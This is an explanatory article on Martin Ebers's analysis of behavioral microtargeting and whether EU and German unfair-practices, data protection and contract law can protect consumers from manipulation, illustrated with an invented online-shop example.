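# Martin Ebers on behavioral microtargeting and the manipulation of consumers

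## What behavioral microtargeting is and what Ebers asked about it

Behavioral microtargeting uses data about a person's behavior and inferred traits to choose the message, offer or moment most likely to influence that person. Political campaigns made the practice famous, especially through the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, an analytics firm that worked on the 2016 US presidential election. Shops, insurers and banks use much the same techniques to sell things. Commercial use raises a separate legal problem because it often ends in a contract, which leaves the customer owing money for something they might not have bought otherwise.

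Martin Ebers, a German legal scholar, took up that problem in 2018. According to the Robotics & AI Law Society (RAILS), of which he is president, he teaches IT law at the University of Tartu in Estonia and is a permanent research fellow at the Humboldt University of Berlin. He had previously written on European private and consumer law, including the legal definition of a consumer and rights and remedies under EU law.

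His article, "Beeinflussung und Manipulation von Kunden durch 'Behavioral Microtargeting'" ("Influencing and Manipulating Customers through 'Behavioral Microtargeting'"), appeared in the German journal *MultiMedia und Recht*. In it, he asks what civil law can do when companies use algorithms to steer their customers' behavior. Civil law here means the rules that govern dealings between private parties, especially contracts. Those rules rest on private autonomy, the principle that people bind themselves by their own free decisions. Kaden (2026), in *Der personalisiert angebahnte (unerwünschte) Vertrag* ("The Personalized (Unwanted) Contract"), cites the article for the fear that this autonomy is eroding, and for the more concrete worry that personalized marketing leads people into contracts they would not otherwise have made, or not on those terms.

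Ebers (2021) restated the argument in English three years later, in *Liability For Artificial Intelligence And EU Consumer Law*. He uses "online behavioral advertising" to mean targeting consumers through their behavior and cognitive biases so that they make decisions that may go against their best interests. This is narrower than microtargeting in general, which also includes showing running shoes to someone who has just searched for them, a practice hardly anyone would want a court to stop. Ebers is concerned with cases where the company profits from a consumer's weakness, and he concludes that the law in 2021 gave consumers rather limited protection against them.

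### From data to offer

Behavioral microtargeting starts with collecting data. An online shop records what visitors search for, click on, put in the basket and abandon. The Austrian Parliament's briefing *Microtargeting* (2018) also lists Facebook profiles and likes, search histories and public records as sources. If a company cannot observe something itself, it can often buy the data from data brokers, firms that trade in personal data.

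Researchers or marketers then infer people's characteristics from their digital traces. They train a statistical model on a group whose characteristics they already know, usually from a questionnaire, to find which traces go with which characteristics. The model can then estimate the characteristics of people who never filled in a questionnaire. According to *Online reading habits can reveal personality traits*, an algorithm with 300 of a user's Facebook likes can judge that user's personality more accurately than the user's spouse can.

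Personality traits last for years, but a company may also try to infer a state, such as tiredness or a low mood, which may be gone in an hour. Kaden therefore treats psychological targeting and emotional targeting as separate methods. The difference matters because most of the public evidence concerns traits, while much of the worry concerns states.

The company uses the profile to choose the message, the offer, the timing and sometimes the price. *Manipulation by algorithms* contrasts this with an ordinary shop window, where interested passers-by decide for themselves to walk in. A trader who uses targeting selects customers in advance because it believes they will be particularly receptive.

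The last two steps are measurement and adjustment. The company shows different versions to comparable groups, counts the purchases, keeps the version that sold more and starts again. *Commercial manipulation in the time of AI*, an essay on the blog of Ebers's society, RAILS, describes this loop as a break with older marketing. The maxim "know your customer" assumes that customers have preferences before the seller approaches them, whereas continuous automated experiments can change customers' behavior.

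A company can exploit people without anyone there deciding to do so. If tired people buy more late in the evening, software designed only to raise sales will increasingly target them then, and the marketing department may never learn why sales rose.

### Informing, persuading, nudging, manipulating

A seller can influence a purchase in several ways. Stating that a kettle holds 1.7 liters informs the customer. Arguing that it will pay for itself in saved electricity is persuasion, since the customer can see the attempt and weigh the argument. Listing the more expensive kettle first is a nudge, which changes how a choice is presented to make one option more likely without removing the others. Manipulation is harder to define, but Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, describe it as hidden influence that works by exploiting weaknesses in a person's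 decision-making. It differs from coercion, which the victim notices, and from deception, because it doesn't require a false belief.

Ebers sees only a very fine line between informing, nudging and manipulation. He makes this point about contract law, which traditionally protects against things like threats, mistakes and misrepresentation, and which he finds hard to apply to subtle influence. For example, a shop might send the message "The kettle is back in stock" to two customers, one because she asked to be notified and the other because a model predicted that she would buy almost anything at that hour. Both get the same true message with the same button, so the difference lies in the second customer's condition and the shop's reason for writing to her then.

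The definition by Susser and his colleagues seems to distinguish the two messages clearly, since the second covertly exploits a weakness and the first does not. But applying the definition requires knowing what the model had inferred and what it was optimizing for. The company holds that information, so a customer or a judge may be unable to tell which kind of message was sent.

### What the customer does not know

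Consumer law has long dealt with sellers who know more than buyers. In the classic case, a used-car dealer knows the condition of the gearbox and the buyer does not, so the law makes the dealer disclose it. Ebers thinks AI in consumer markets creates a new asymmetry, of power as well as information. The seller now also knows things about the buyer, including habits and biases the buyer may not be aware of.

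Customers also usually do not realize that a company has fitted the advertising, information, price or contract terms to a profile, and they assume everybody gets the same. Ebers gives the example of a business that refuses a contract, or offers poor conditions, because of a score. Even a consumer who suspects this usually cannot find out how the score was produced. Companies guard their algorithms as trade secrets, and many AI systems are opaque and unpredictable, so even an authority may be unable to trace a decision and check whether it was lawful. EU law partly addresses this problem. Since a 2019 reform, it has required traders to say when an automated process has personalized a price, but not when one has chosen the message or its timing.

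Personalization can also benefit consumers, and Ebers does not claim that it is bad in itself. Ebers and Navas (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and Consumer Protection*, expect that companies could use the same profiles to fit information and contracts to an individual's needs. Customers may also save time searching. Kaden cites a survey by the consultancy PwC in which 31% of respondents preferred personalized advertising to non-personalized advertising.

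### Does it work?

The argument depends on the factual premise that such targeting changes what people buy. In the best-known test, from 2017, Sandra Matz, Michal Kosinski and two colleagues ran three field experiments on Facebook, involving over 3.5 million people according to *Utilizing Social Media Data for Psychoanalysis to Study Human Personality*. Facebook did not let advertisers select users by personality, so the researchers selected them by likes that tend to go with a high or low score on one trait, either extraversion or openness to experience (roughly, curiosity and a taste for the new). Users then saw an ad that either matched their presumed personality or did not.

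In the largest of the experiments, women saw ads for cosmetics. The ads written for extraverts used lines such as "Dance like no one's watching (but they totally are)", and those written for introverts used lines such as "Beauty doesn't have to shout". Across the three experiments, ads that matched the viewer's personality brought up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases than mismatched or unpersonalized ads.

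The cosmetics campaign reached about 3.1 million women and led to 390 purchases, or about one for every 8,000 women. A 50% increase in sales is a fine result for a retailer, but it is very weak evidence of how far anyone can steer a particular woman. The researchers did not claim that every individual could be targeted successfully.

In a 2018 letter to the journal that had published the experiments, Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson objected that the researchers had not assigned the ads at random. Within each audience, Facebook's software selects who sees an ad, favoring users who seem likely to respond. The women who saw the matching ad may therefore already have differed from the women who saw the other one. Matz and her colleagues replied that Facebook's optimization was highly unlikely to explain their results. They may well be right, but without random assignment the 50%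 figure is best treated as suggestive.

Experiments in which the researchers control who sees what avoid this difficulty, but they measure opinions instead of purchases. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, published in 2024, participants rated iPhone ads that an AI system had written for different personalities. For the ad aimed at extraverts, participants who scored one standard deviation higher on extraversion were willing to pay about $33 more for the phone. The corresponding figure for openness was $19, but the statistical uncertainty was large enough to include no effect.

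Researchers have run similar tests on political ads. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* comprises four studies, each with between 440 and 804 British participants, who rated the persuasiveness of ten ads in Facebook's format. They rated ads that fit their personality as more persuasive, though such ratings track measured attitudes or intentions only moderately, with a correlation of 0.41 in one meta-analysis. A 2025 study, *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, started from this finding and bears directly on Ebers's point about ignorance. The researchers told people they were being targeted, but the matching ads kept an advantage. In an earlier study, *Boosting people’s ability to detect microtargeted advertising*, people who first learned how extraverted they were became clearly better at spotting ads aimed at them. People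 can apparently recognize a targeted ad and still find it convincing.

Studies from 2025 reached different results on whether personalization makes language models more persuasive in conversation. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate a human or GPT-4 online. When GPT-4 had a few facts about its opponent, such as age, education and political affiliation, it was more persuasive than a human in 64% of the debates where the two were not equally persuasive. Without those facts it did about as well as a human. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people and found that personalization made little difference. Additional training for persuasiveness raised the persuasive effect by as much as 51%,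 and better instructions to the model raised it by as much as 27%. This much larger study suggests that a language model may not need to know much about people to persuade them. The effect of exposure to microtargeting over time looks weaker still. Zarouali and Schreurs (2026), in *From informed to overwhelmed*, found no significant link between changes in how much political microtargeting a person saw and changes in that person's interest in politics.

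So the premise holds in a modest form, since fitting a message to a person's traits can raise the average response somewhat in some settings. None of these experiments tests the case that troubles Ebers most, the customer in a temporary state of weakness. Companies with millions of customers could easily run that test, but they have little reason to publish the result.

### An invented example

Ebers's question does not depend on large effects, because a small one adds up over many customers. The following case is invented, numbers included.

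An online shop infers from browsing behavior when each of 10,000 customers is tired and impulsive, and sends each of them an offer for an 80-euro product at that moment. Everything in the offer is true, the price is the same for everyone, there is no countdown clock, and the customer can close the message with one tap. The timing raises the share of customers who buy from 2% to 3%, or from 200 sales to 300.

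The shop can know this quite precisely if it has sent the same offer at random times to a comparable group. Assuming that the timing deterred nobody, 100 of the 300 buyers would not otherwise have bought, and together they spent 8,000 euros. But the comparison gives only a total. Each buyer received the message at a weak moment and then bought, and there is no record of what the same person would have done on a better evening. For a buyer chosen at random, the chance that the timing made the difference is one in three, but neither the shop nor the buyers can tell which 100 they are.

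## Unfair commercial practices law as a limit on manipulation

Unfair commercial practices law is the obvious one to try against the shop in the invented example. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 (UCPD) bans unfair conduct by traders towards consumers before, during and after a sale. Germany applies it through its Act against Unfair Competition (UWG). Outside a few fields such as financial services and real estate, the directive sets both the minimum and the maximum level of protection, so a German court cannot add stricter rules even if it finds the protection too weak.

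A practice can be unfair because it is on a blacklist, is misleading or aggressive, or falls under a general clause covering other unfair practices. The blacklist includes, for example, false claims that an offer is about to expire and persistent unwanted messages. The shop did neither, since it sent each customer a single truthful offer, timed for a weak moment. Section 7 UWG generally requires consent to advertising by e-mail, with an exception for existing customers, but that rule does not depend on why the shop chose that hour.

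### Misleading practices

Under Article 6 UCPD and section 5 UWG, a practice is misleading if it contains false information or otherwise deceives the average consumer, and is likely to lead them to make a decision they would not have made without it. The shop's offer contains no false information to correct.

Traders can also mislead by omission. Article 7 UCPD and section 5a UWG forbid them to leave out material information that the average consumer needs for an informed decision, and a customer might well want to know that a shop is writing to her now because she seems tired. Information that other EU law requires traders to disclose counts as material. No such duty covers the choice of moment, so a court would have to decide for itself that the timing was material. Even that finding might not help customers much, because the shop would add a notice, and in the political experiments a warning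 did not cancel the effect of matching ads.

### Aggressive practices and the need for pressure

Article 8 UCPD and section 4a UWG ban practices that significantly impair the average consumer's freedom of choice through harassment, coercion or undue influence. A single message that a consumer can dismiss with a tap is neither harassment nor coercion, but it could more plausibly be undue influence. The directive defines undue influence as exploiting a position of power over the consumer to apply pressure, even without force or threats, in a way that significantly limits the consumer's ability to make an informed decision.

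The shop's knowledge of its customers arguably gives it a position of power, but the shop applies no pressure. In *Orange Polska*, a 2019 case about a phone company whose customers had to sign their contracts in front of the courier, the EU Court of Justice held that undue influence involves actively forcing the consumer's will through some degree of pressure. The courier's presence alone was not enough, but it could be undue influence if the courier warned that the terms would get worse unless the customer signed at once.

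Article 9 UCPD lists factors that seem to fit the example, but they only help a court decide whether there was harassment, coercion or undue influence, which must still be established. The factors include the timing of the practice and the trader's knowing exploitation of a misfortune or circumstance "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgement". The German version expressly includes fear and situations of distress. An ordinary tired evening, however, is hard to describe as a grave circumstance.

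This prohibition therefore works best against sellers who time their messages poorly. A shop that sends seven messages in one night risks a finding of harassment, but it is less likely to face one if it can predict when a single message will be enough.

### The general clause

That leaves Article 5(2) UCPD, which section 3(2) UWG follows and which sets two conditions. First, the practice must be contrary to professional diligence, meaning the skill and care that consumers can reasonably expect from a trader, in line with honest market practice and good faith. Second, it must materially distort the average consumer's economic behavior, or be likely to. A practice distorts behavior if it appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision and so causes them to make a decision they would not otherwise have made. The EU later borrowed this distortion test for its AI Act.

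A judge could find that waiting for customers to tire violates good faith. Distortion is harder to establish, because the buyers had all the information they needed and the shop exploited their reduced ability to use it. The result also depends on whose behavior the court examines.

The average consumer is reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect. If a practice is directed at a particular group, the court looks at the average member of that group. Article 5(3) gives special protection to a clearly identifiable group that is particularly vulnerable because of mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity, if the trader could reasonably foresee the effect. A 38-year-old engineer who is temporarily tired when she shops at eleven at night after a bad day fits none of these descriptions.

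Suppose a court treats the 10,000 tired customers as the targeted group. The timing changed the decision of 100 of them. Of the rest, 9,700 bought nothing and 200 would have bought anyway. Under the directive's recitals, the average consumer test is not statistical and judges must determine the typical reaction themselves, so these figures don't decide the case. But the typical reaction was to ignore the offer, and a test based on the typical reaction is poorly suited to a practice that makes its money from one customer in a hundred.

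### The gaps that Ebers reports

In his 2021 paper, Ebers names two shortcomings of the directive, and the example illustrates both. The definition of aggressive practices seems too narrow, because it requires pressure, which subtle nudging normally doesn't involve. The categories of average and vulnerable consumer are too narrow and static, because companies can now exploit temporary vulnerabilities as well as those caused by age, infirmity or credulity.

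Ebers presents these points as the shared result of many legal studies, not as his own discovery. The supporting footnote cites his 2018 article alongside work by Federico Galli, Natali Helberger and Eliza Mik for the general finding that the directive falls short, but it doesn't show which of the four first made which point. The contract law argument is the only one he credits solely to the 2018 article.

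### Is the existing law merely underused?

Mark Leiser, cited in the same footnote, disagrees. He argued in 2020 that EU consumer protection law has been underused and is "ripe for shining light on malicious and manipulative dark patterns", which are user interfaces designed to impair the user's decision. If he is right, the problem is that authorities and claimants have not brought the cases they could have.

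This argument has considerable merit. The general clause does not require pressure, and it covers practices that are likely to distort behavior, so nobody has to find the 100 customers. The Court of Justice also interprets "transactional decision" broadly, and held in *Trento Sviluppo* (2013) that it includes entering a shop. If clicking through to the offer also counts, the timing may have affected many more people than those who bought.

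In December 2021, some months after Ebers's paper, the European Commission published guidance on the directive that moves considerably in this direction. It describes vulnerability as dynamic and situational, and treats infirmity, age and credulity as examples rather than a complete list. The directive's recitals support this reading, since they introduce the same characteristics with "such as". For highly personalized practices, the guidance allows a court to take the perspective of the single person targeted. It also suggests that using knowledge of someone's vulnerability may amount to undue influence, and gives the example of a trader who detects that a teenager is in a vulnerable mood and times emotional advertising accordingly.

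On paper, the guidance answers much of the complaint about static categories. It helps less with pressure, because it is hard to identify the source of pressure on the teenager if the ad is gentle. The guidance also doesn't bind courts. Leiser's optimism suits dark patterns better than the hypothetical shop, because an investigator can take a screenshot of a hidden cancel button, while a screenshot of the shop's offer would show nothing wrong.

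Philipp Hacker's *Manipulation by algorithms* and the Galli chapter that Ebers cites both examine the directive together with data protection law, and Hacker adds privacy law. The combination is useful because the Commission's guidance allows a court to consider a data protection breach when deciding whether a practice is unfair. This makes it easier to act against a shop that gathered its data unlawfully, but not against one that complied with data protection law.

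Helberger and her co-authors want to change the benchmark. In work for the European consumer organization BEUC in 2021, and in an article the following year, they argue that digital vulnerability is universal because it arises from the relationship between consumers and companies that collect data about them, design the environment where they make choices, and can keep testing until they find what works on whom. Anyone can therefore become vulnerable, and in their view it is a mistake to look for a special group. *Digital Fairness Act* (Albert, Sax and Helberger, 2026) traces manipulative design to the incentives of businesses that depend on engagement, and to the same imbalances of power and information.

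DIGITALEUROPE (2025), which represents technology companies, maintains that existing law already covers manipulative design and that redefining the average consumer would create vague standards. CIPL (2026), an industry think tank on data policy, warns that broad notions of vulnerability could conflict with data minimization, the duty to collect no more personal data than necessary. That worry is reasonable if the law makes shops check who is vulnerable, but it has little force when a shop has already inferred that a customer is vulnerable and is using this to sell things.

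The better objection to treating every consumer as vulnerable is that it is too vague about what the law protects them from. The engineer would be protected, but a court would still have to distinguish exploiting her tiredness from simply advertising running shoes to her.

### Compass Banca

In 2024 the Court of Justice had a chance to reconsider the concept of the average consumer. Hinrichs and De Hert (2025) set out the facts in *Case C-646/22 Compass Banca*. An Italian bank offered insurance, partly covering risks unrelated to the loan, to customers who were signing for a loan. The insurance was optional, but the Italian competition authority found that customers commonly thought the two were a single package. The authority wanted a seven-day pause between the two signatures, but the bank refused, calling it disproportionate. In 2019 the authority fined the bank 4.7 million euros for an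 aggressive practice, noting that people who ask for loans typically need money quickly.

The case reached Italy's Council of State, which asked whether the average consumer should still be treated as a perfectly rational economic actor, given what psychology has found about human decisions. The Court replied that the average consumer had never been perfectly rational, only *reasonably* observant and circumspect. That standard leaves room for cognitive biases, the systematic errors that competent people make. But a risk of bias is not enough, and it must be "duly established" that, in the particular circumstances, the practice materially distorts the average consumer's behavior.

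In *The bounded rationality of the average consumer*, Poznański sees room for courts to define the average consumer differently. Hinrichs and De Hert call the change very cautious and expect national courts to disagree about when a distortion is duly established. They also note that the Court did not consider whether vulnerability might be universal.

The judgment slightly narrows the gap concerning static categories, because a claimant may now argue that a normal adult is open to a predictable error late at night. It does not change the pressure requirement, since the Court also held that offering the loan and the insurance together is not always aggressive. The standard of proof matters most for the invented shop. The best evidence of distortion would be a comparison between well-timed and randomly timed offers, which the shop holds. A public authority with investigative powers, like the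 Italian one, might obtain it. In Germany, however, competitors and associations bring most of these cases, and they have no general right to inspect a company's internal tests.

### Damages for German consumers

German consumers have been able to claim damages under the UWG themselves only since May 28, 2022, when section 9(2) took effect. It implements a 2019 reform of the directive that required member states to give consumers individual remedies. A trader must compensate consumers if it intentionally or negligently uses an unfair practice that causes them to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken. The claim expires after one year and doesn't cover breaches of the e-mail rule in section 7.

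This closes neither gap, because a buyer must first show that the practice was unfair, and the example already fails at that step. It does address a different complaint, that the law could stop a practice without giving anything back to the people harmed.

Even if a court found the timing unfair, each buyer would have to show that it caused the purchase, and a one-in-three chance is not enough. On those figures alone, all 300 buyers would lose, including the 100 who bought because of the timing. Section 10 UWG suits the situation better because it lets associations claim the profits made from deliberate unfair practices at the expense of many customers, without identifying each victim. The money goes to the federal budget.

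### The Digital Fairness Act

On November 11, 2026, the Commission proposed replacing the directive with a regulation, the Digital Fairness Act. As of December 2026, neither the European Parliament nor the Council, which represents the member states' governments, has taken a position on it. The act would apply twelve months after entering into force. It would bind traders directly rather than through 27 national laws, and the Commission could itself pursue some large cross-border infringements, with fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

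The explanatory memorandum to the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) states that the proposal keeps the substance of the rules on aggressive practices. Pressure would thus remain a condition under those rules, but not under a new Article 10. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), this article would forbid any trader to design, organize or operate an online interface in a way that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or otherwise materially distort their economic behavior. The EU's Digital Services Act already has a similar rule, but it applies only to online platforms and excludes practices that the UCPD covers.

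That would largely close the gap for dark patterns, but it is less clear whether it covers the invented shop. The shop's app looks the same at eleven at night as at noon, so a court would have to accept that choosing when to show an offer is part of "operating" an interface. That reading seems possible, though the shop's lawyers would certainly dispute it.

The proposal also expands the definition of vulnerability. In addition to disability, age and credulity, it would include any specific misfortune or circumstance grave enough to impair the consumer's judgment. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome this as recognition that vulnerability can result from personal circumstances. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, criticizes the new test and stresses that exhaustion,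 loneliness or financial pressure can change how anyone responds to a seller.

Both have a point. The text drops the idea that only fixed groups are vulnerable. But the Commission took the new wording from the old list of factors for aggressive practices, including the requirement that a circumstance be grave, so it would probably cover bereavement but not ordinary evening tiredness. On this point the proposal may be narrower than the 2021 guidance, which mentions mood without requiring it to be grave. The law firm Osborne Clarke points out that Britain has gone further by defining vulnerability to include a consumer's individual circumstances.

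The rules on personalization come closest to covering microtargeting, but they would not cover the example either. Article 12 would ban advertising based on profiling if the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the consumer is a minor, or if the profile uses specially protected data, such as data on health or religion. Article 13 would restrict harmful personalized prices for minors and vulnerable consumers, but the shop in the example charged everyone 80 euros. The Commission's preferred option in its impact assessment included a general ban on personalized advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities, but Article 12 does not include that ban, as the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog observes.

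That ban would have addressed Ebers's concern most directly. Dachwitz (2026), in *Eine verpasste Chance* ("A Missed Opportunity"), complains that the proposal leaves the tracking and data trade behind online advertising untouched. BEUC, in *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers*, supports the proposal for its clearer limits. Parliament and the Council could still restore the ban.

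## Data protection and contract law as limits on manipulation

Unfair practices law regulates how a trader treats its customers. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies earlier, to the data on which that treatment is based. The GDPR covers any information relating to an identifiable person, including inferences, so a note in a customer's profile that she is probably tired counts as personal data.

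### What the GDPR controls

Anyone who processes personal data needs one of the legal bases listed in Article 6 of the GDPR. For targeting, the realistic options are the customer's consent and the shop's own "legitimate interests", which the shop must weigh against the customer's. Under the GDPR's recitals, direct marketing can be a legitimate interest. But in 2023, in a dispute between Meta and the German competition authority, the EU Court of Justice held that Meta's interest in financing Facebook through personalized advertising did not justify processing users' data without their consent. The court would be unlikely to be more lenient with a shop that estimates how tired people are.

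Consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and the customer can withdraw it at any time. A banner promising "more relevant offers" probably doesn't inform her that the shop will write to her when she is most tired. The shop could fix that by adding a sentence, but most people would click it away. Kaden raises legal and behavioral-economic doubts about whether consent protects private autonomy. Relying on consent is somewhat circular, because the habits that make people buy at a weak moment also make them accept the banner.

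Article 21 of the GDPR gives consumers stronger protection. A customer can object to direct marketing at any time without giving a reason, and the company must then stop using her data for it, including for related profiling. But she has to know what she is objecting to, and her objection doesn't affect purchases she has already made.

All these rules concern the use of data. Suppose a competing shop shows every visitor the same offer at eleven at night because people in general buy more impulsively then. The shop needs no profile to do this, so the GDPR does not restrict the timing, though the effect on a tired visitor may be the same. The German state justice ministries' working group on digital law, Arbeitsgruppe „Digitaler Neustart“, noted a similar limit in *Berichte vom 1. Oktober 2018 und 15. April 2019* (2019). The GDPR protects people's free development only against threats from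 the processing of personal data, and it does not stop companies from sorting people by data that are revealing but not personal.

The GDPR requires processing to be "fair", and a data protection authority could argue that using an inferred weakness against the person concerned is unfair. That is probably the best argument under the regulation against the invented shop, but fairness is a broad principle, and the authority would have to decide for itself where persuasion becomes manipulation.

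### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing, including profiling, if these have legal effects for them or affect them in a similarly significant way. Ebers argued in 2021 that this right matters little in practice. It has numerous exceptions, such as explicit consent and necessity for a contract, and most decisions prepared by an algorithm are not "solely" automated because a human still takes part in them. He also noted the contrary view of the legal scholar Lee Bygrave, who would count a decision as automated if the human who formally makes it never actively assesses the result.

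The Court of Justice went further in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores how likely people are to meet their payment obligations. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving SCHUFA's information, and SCHUFA argued that only the lender had made a decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the agency could disclaim the decision and the lender would be unable to explain the score, leaving a gap in protection.

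For credit scoring, the ruling greatly weakens Ebers's argument about human involvement, but his argument about the exceptions still stands. His Örebro University staff page, *Martin Ebers*, lists a 2024 note by him on the judgment, and the note's title describes external scoring as an automated individual decision.

The ruling matters much less for targeted advertising, where human involvement was never the main obstacle. The invented shop's software picks the moment by itself, so the decision is automated enough, but it is doubtful that an offer for an 80-euro product affects anyone as significantly as being refused a loan. In guidelines revised in 2018, Europe's data protection authorities took the view that targeted advertising typically has no such effect, but may have one if the advertiser uses knowledge of the vulnerabilities of the people it targets. That helps the customer somewhat,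 though the shop would reply that she decided to buy, whereas the loan applicant in the SCHUFA case had no say in the refusal.

In 2025 Ebers also published two notes on a related case, C-203/22, one on the Advocate General's opinion and one on the judgment. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that she could demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A bare formula would not be enough, but an explanation of how far different data would have changed the result might be. If the company invokes trade secrets, it must submit the information to the authority or court, which then weighs the competing interests.

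The shop's customer would like to ask whether the shop would have written to her at that hour if she had not seemed tired. But the Court was interpreting a right to information about automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR, so she would first have to show that the timing of an advertisement is such a decision.

### An unlawful use of data and a valid contract

Ebers rejects two arguments that a breach of the GDPR could invalidate a customer's purchase contract. One is that the contract could be void if Article 22 is a prohibition. The other is that, if Article 22 is only a right, the customer could perhaps avoid the contract, meaning undo it by her own declaration. He rejects them because the GDPR is not intended to harmonize national contract law. Article 8(3) makes this explicit for children's consent, which he treats as an example of a general principle.

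In SCHUFA, the Court settled the preliminary question by reading Article 22 as a prohibition in principle that applies even if nobody invokes it. That makes the first route look a little better in Germany, where section 134 of the Civil Code (BGB) voids transactions that violate a statutory prohibition unless the statute implies otherwise. But the Court did not address contracts, and Ebers's reasoning still seems right. Automatic nullity would also be a clumsy remedy in the invented example, where 200 of the 300 buyers would have bought the product anyway and may be happy with it.

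Article 82 GDPR entitles people to compensation for damage caused by a breach of the regulation. A buyer who wants her money back under that article must therefore show that the unlawful use of her data led to the purchase.

### Profiling on online platforms

The Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, bans some targeting. Online platforms may not show ads based on profiling that uses specially protected data, such as health data. They also may not show ads based on profiling with a user's personal data if they are reasonably certain that the user is a minor. They must label ads and disclose the main parameters used to decide who sees them.

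These bans apply without proof of influence, which makes them much easier to enforce than anything in contract law. But they bind only platforms, such as social networks and marketplaces that host other people's content, with an exception for small companies. A shop that sells its own goods and writes to its own customers is not a platform. If the shop advertises on Instagram, the rules apply to Instagram, but they may still not cover the ad, because ordinary tiredness is not obviously health data and the customer in the example is an adult.

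### Why subtle steering fits no contract doctrine

Contract law, unlike data protection law, can release the customer from the purchase, but Ebers cites his 2018 article to argue that it rarely will in cases of behavioral advertising and subtle nudging. He finds it difficult to bring these practices under duress, mistake, undue influence, misrepresentation or *culpa in contrahendo* (liability for fault in pre-contractual dealings), and the German provisions show why.

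Section 123 BGB lets a person avoid a contract made because of deceit or an unlawful threat. Deceit requires a false belief, and the shop's customer has none about the product or the price. Silence can count as deceit where there is a duty to speak, but sellers have no general duty to reveal their sales methods. Meier (2022), in *Täuschung und Manipulation im Privatrecht* ("Deception and Manipulation in Private Law"), distinguishes deception, which works through untrue statements, from manipulation, which appeals to emotions and automatic reactions. A court can compare a statement with the facts, but that comparison doesn't help when a true message arrives at a bad moment. A threat requires the speaker to announce some harm that he claims to control, and the shop announced none.

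Mistake under section 119 covers slips (such as ordering eleven when one meant one), misunderstandings about what one is declaring, and errors about essential characteristics of the goods. Mistaken reasons for wanting the goods generally do not count. Section 105(2) voids declarations that someone makes while unconscious or temporarily mentally disturbed, but being tired after work falls far short of that threshold.

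The usury provision, section 138(2), applies only if someone exploits another person's predicament, inexperience, lack of judgment or "considerable weakness of will", and if what the two sides give is conspicuously disproportionate. The shop seems to meet the first requirement, but for the second, courts commonly look for a price of about twice the value. If the product is worth 80 euros, the claim fails, however weak the buyer's will was. The general rule against immoral transactions in section 138(1) requires no fixed disproportion, but a court would have to find an ordinary sale at an ordinary price immoral because of the advertisement's timing.

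The English doctrine of undue influence has no direct German counterpart. It deals with actual pressure and with relationships of trust, such as the one between a solicitor and a client. Few consumers have that kind of relationship with a shop.

### The duty to negotiate fairly

*Culpa in contrahendo*, now regulated in sections 280(1), 311(2) and 241(2) of the BGB, is the most adaptable of these doctrines. It requires parties preparing a contract to take account of each other's interests. Negligence is enough for liability, and compensation can consist of undoing the contract.

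German labor courts have used *culpa in contrahendo* to develop a duty to negotiate fairly. Friedrich (2026), in *Vorvertraglicher Schutz der Entscheidungsfreiheit* ("Pre-contractual Protection of Freedom of Decision"), treats this duty as a new category of the doctrine and discusses undue influence as the model for it. The Federal Labor Court adopted the duty in February 2019, a year after Ebers's article, in the case of a cleaner who said she was ill when she signed an agreement at home ending her employment. The court held that negotiation is unfair if one side creates or exploits psychological pressure that makes a free and considered decision considerably harder, for example by exploiting an objectively recognizable physical or mental weakness.

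That example is closer to the invented shop than anything else in German contract law, since the shop uses software to detect tiredness, a weakness, and makes money from it. But the court still spoke of pressure, and its 2022 decision set a high threshold. An employee accused of altering purchase prices had to accept or refuse a termination agreement on the spot, and signed after about ten minutes of silence at the table. The court held that the demand for an immediate answer did not in itself make the negotiation unfair. A message that the customer can dismiss with a tap therefore seems unlikely to qualify as unfair. Civil courts could lower the threshold for consumers, but Friedrich has to defend even the existing duty against criticism that it is vague and creates legal uncertainty.

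### One chance in three

Even if a court held that the shop breached a duty by timing its offers as it did, each buyer would face the same obstacle as under section 9(2) UWG, because the chance that the timing made her buy is only one in three. German civil procedure requires the judge to be convinced to a degree that silences reasonable doubt, so even a 60% chance would normally be too low.

The ordinary rule fails the 100 people whom the timing swayed, but shifting the burden of proof would also reward the 200 whom it did not. German courts shift the burden in a similar way when a seller or adviser has failed to give information that it owed. They presume that the customer would have acted on the information, and the other side must prove the opposite. If they applied such a presumption here, the shop could not disprove causation for any particular buyer either, so all 300 would win. The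 shop would refund 24,000 euros, although its timing brought in only 8,000.

A court could also award every buyer a third of the price, about 26.67 euros. The total would then be correct, but each buyer would receive the wrong amount. German law does not generally allow compensation in proportion to probability.

More detailed data might help. Suppose that, among customers who had looked at the product several times without buying it, 0.5% buy after a randomly timed message and 3% after a well-timed one. If a customer in this group buys after a well-timed message, the chance that the timing made the difference is five in six. The shop may well have such figures, because it needs them to decide whom to write to.

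Under German procedure, if one side cannot know the relevant facts and the other easily can, the second side must give details or risk having the court accept the first side's account. Kaden examines whether advertisers could escape this duty by arguing that an explanation is technically impossible, legally impossible or unreasonable. With an opaque model, an explanation may indeed be technically impossible. The customer must also make an initial case that someone targeted her, and most customers who are targeted do not know it.

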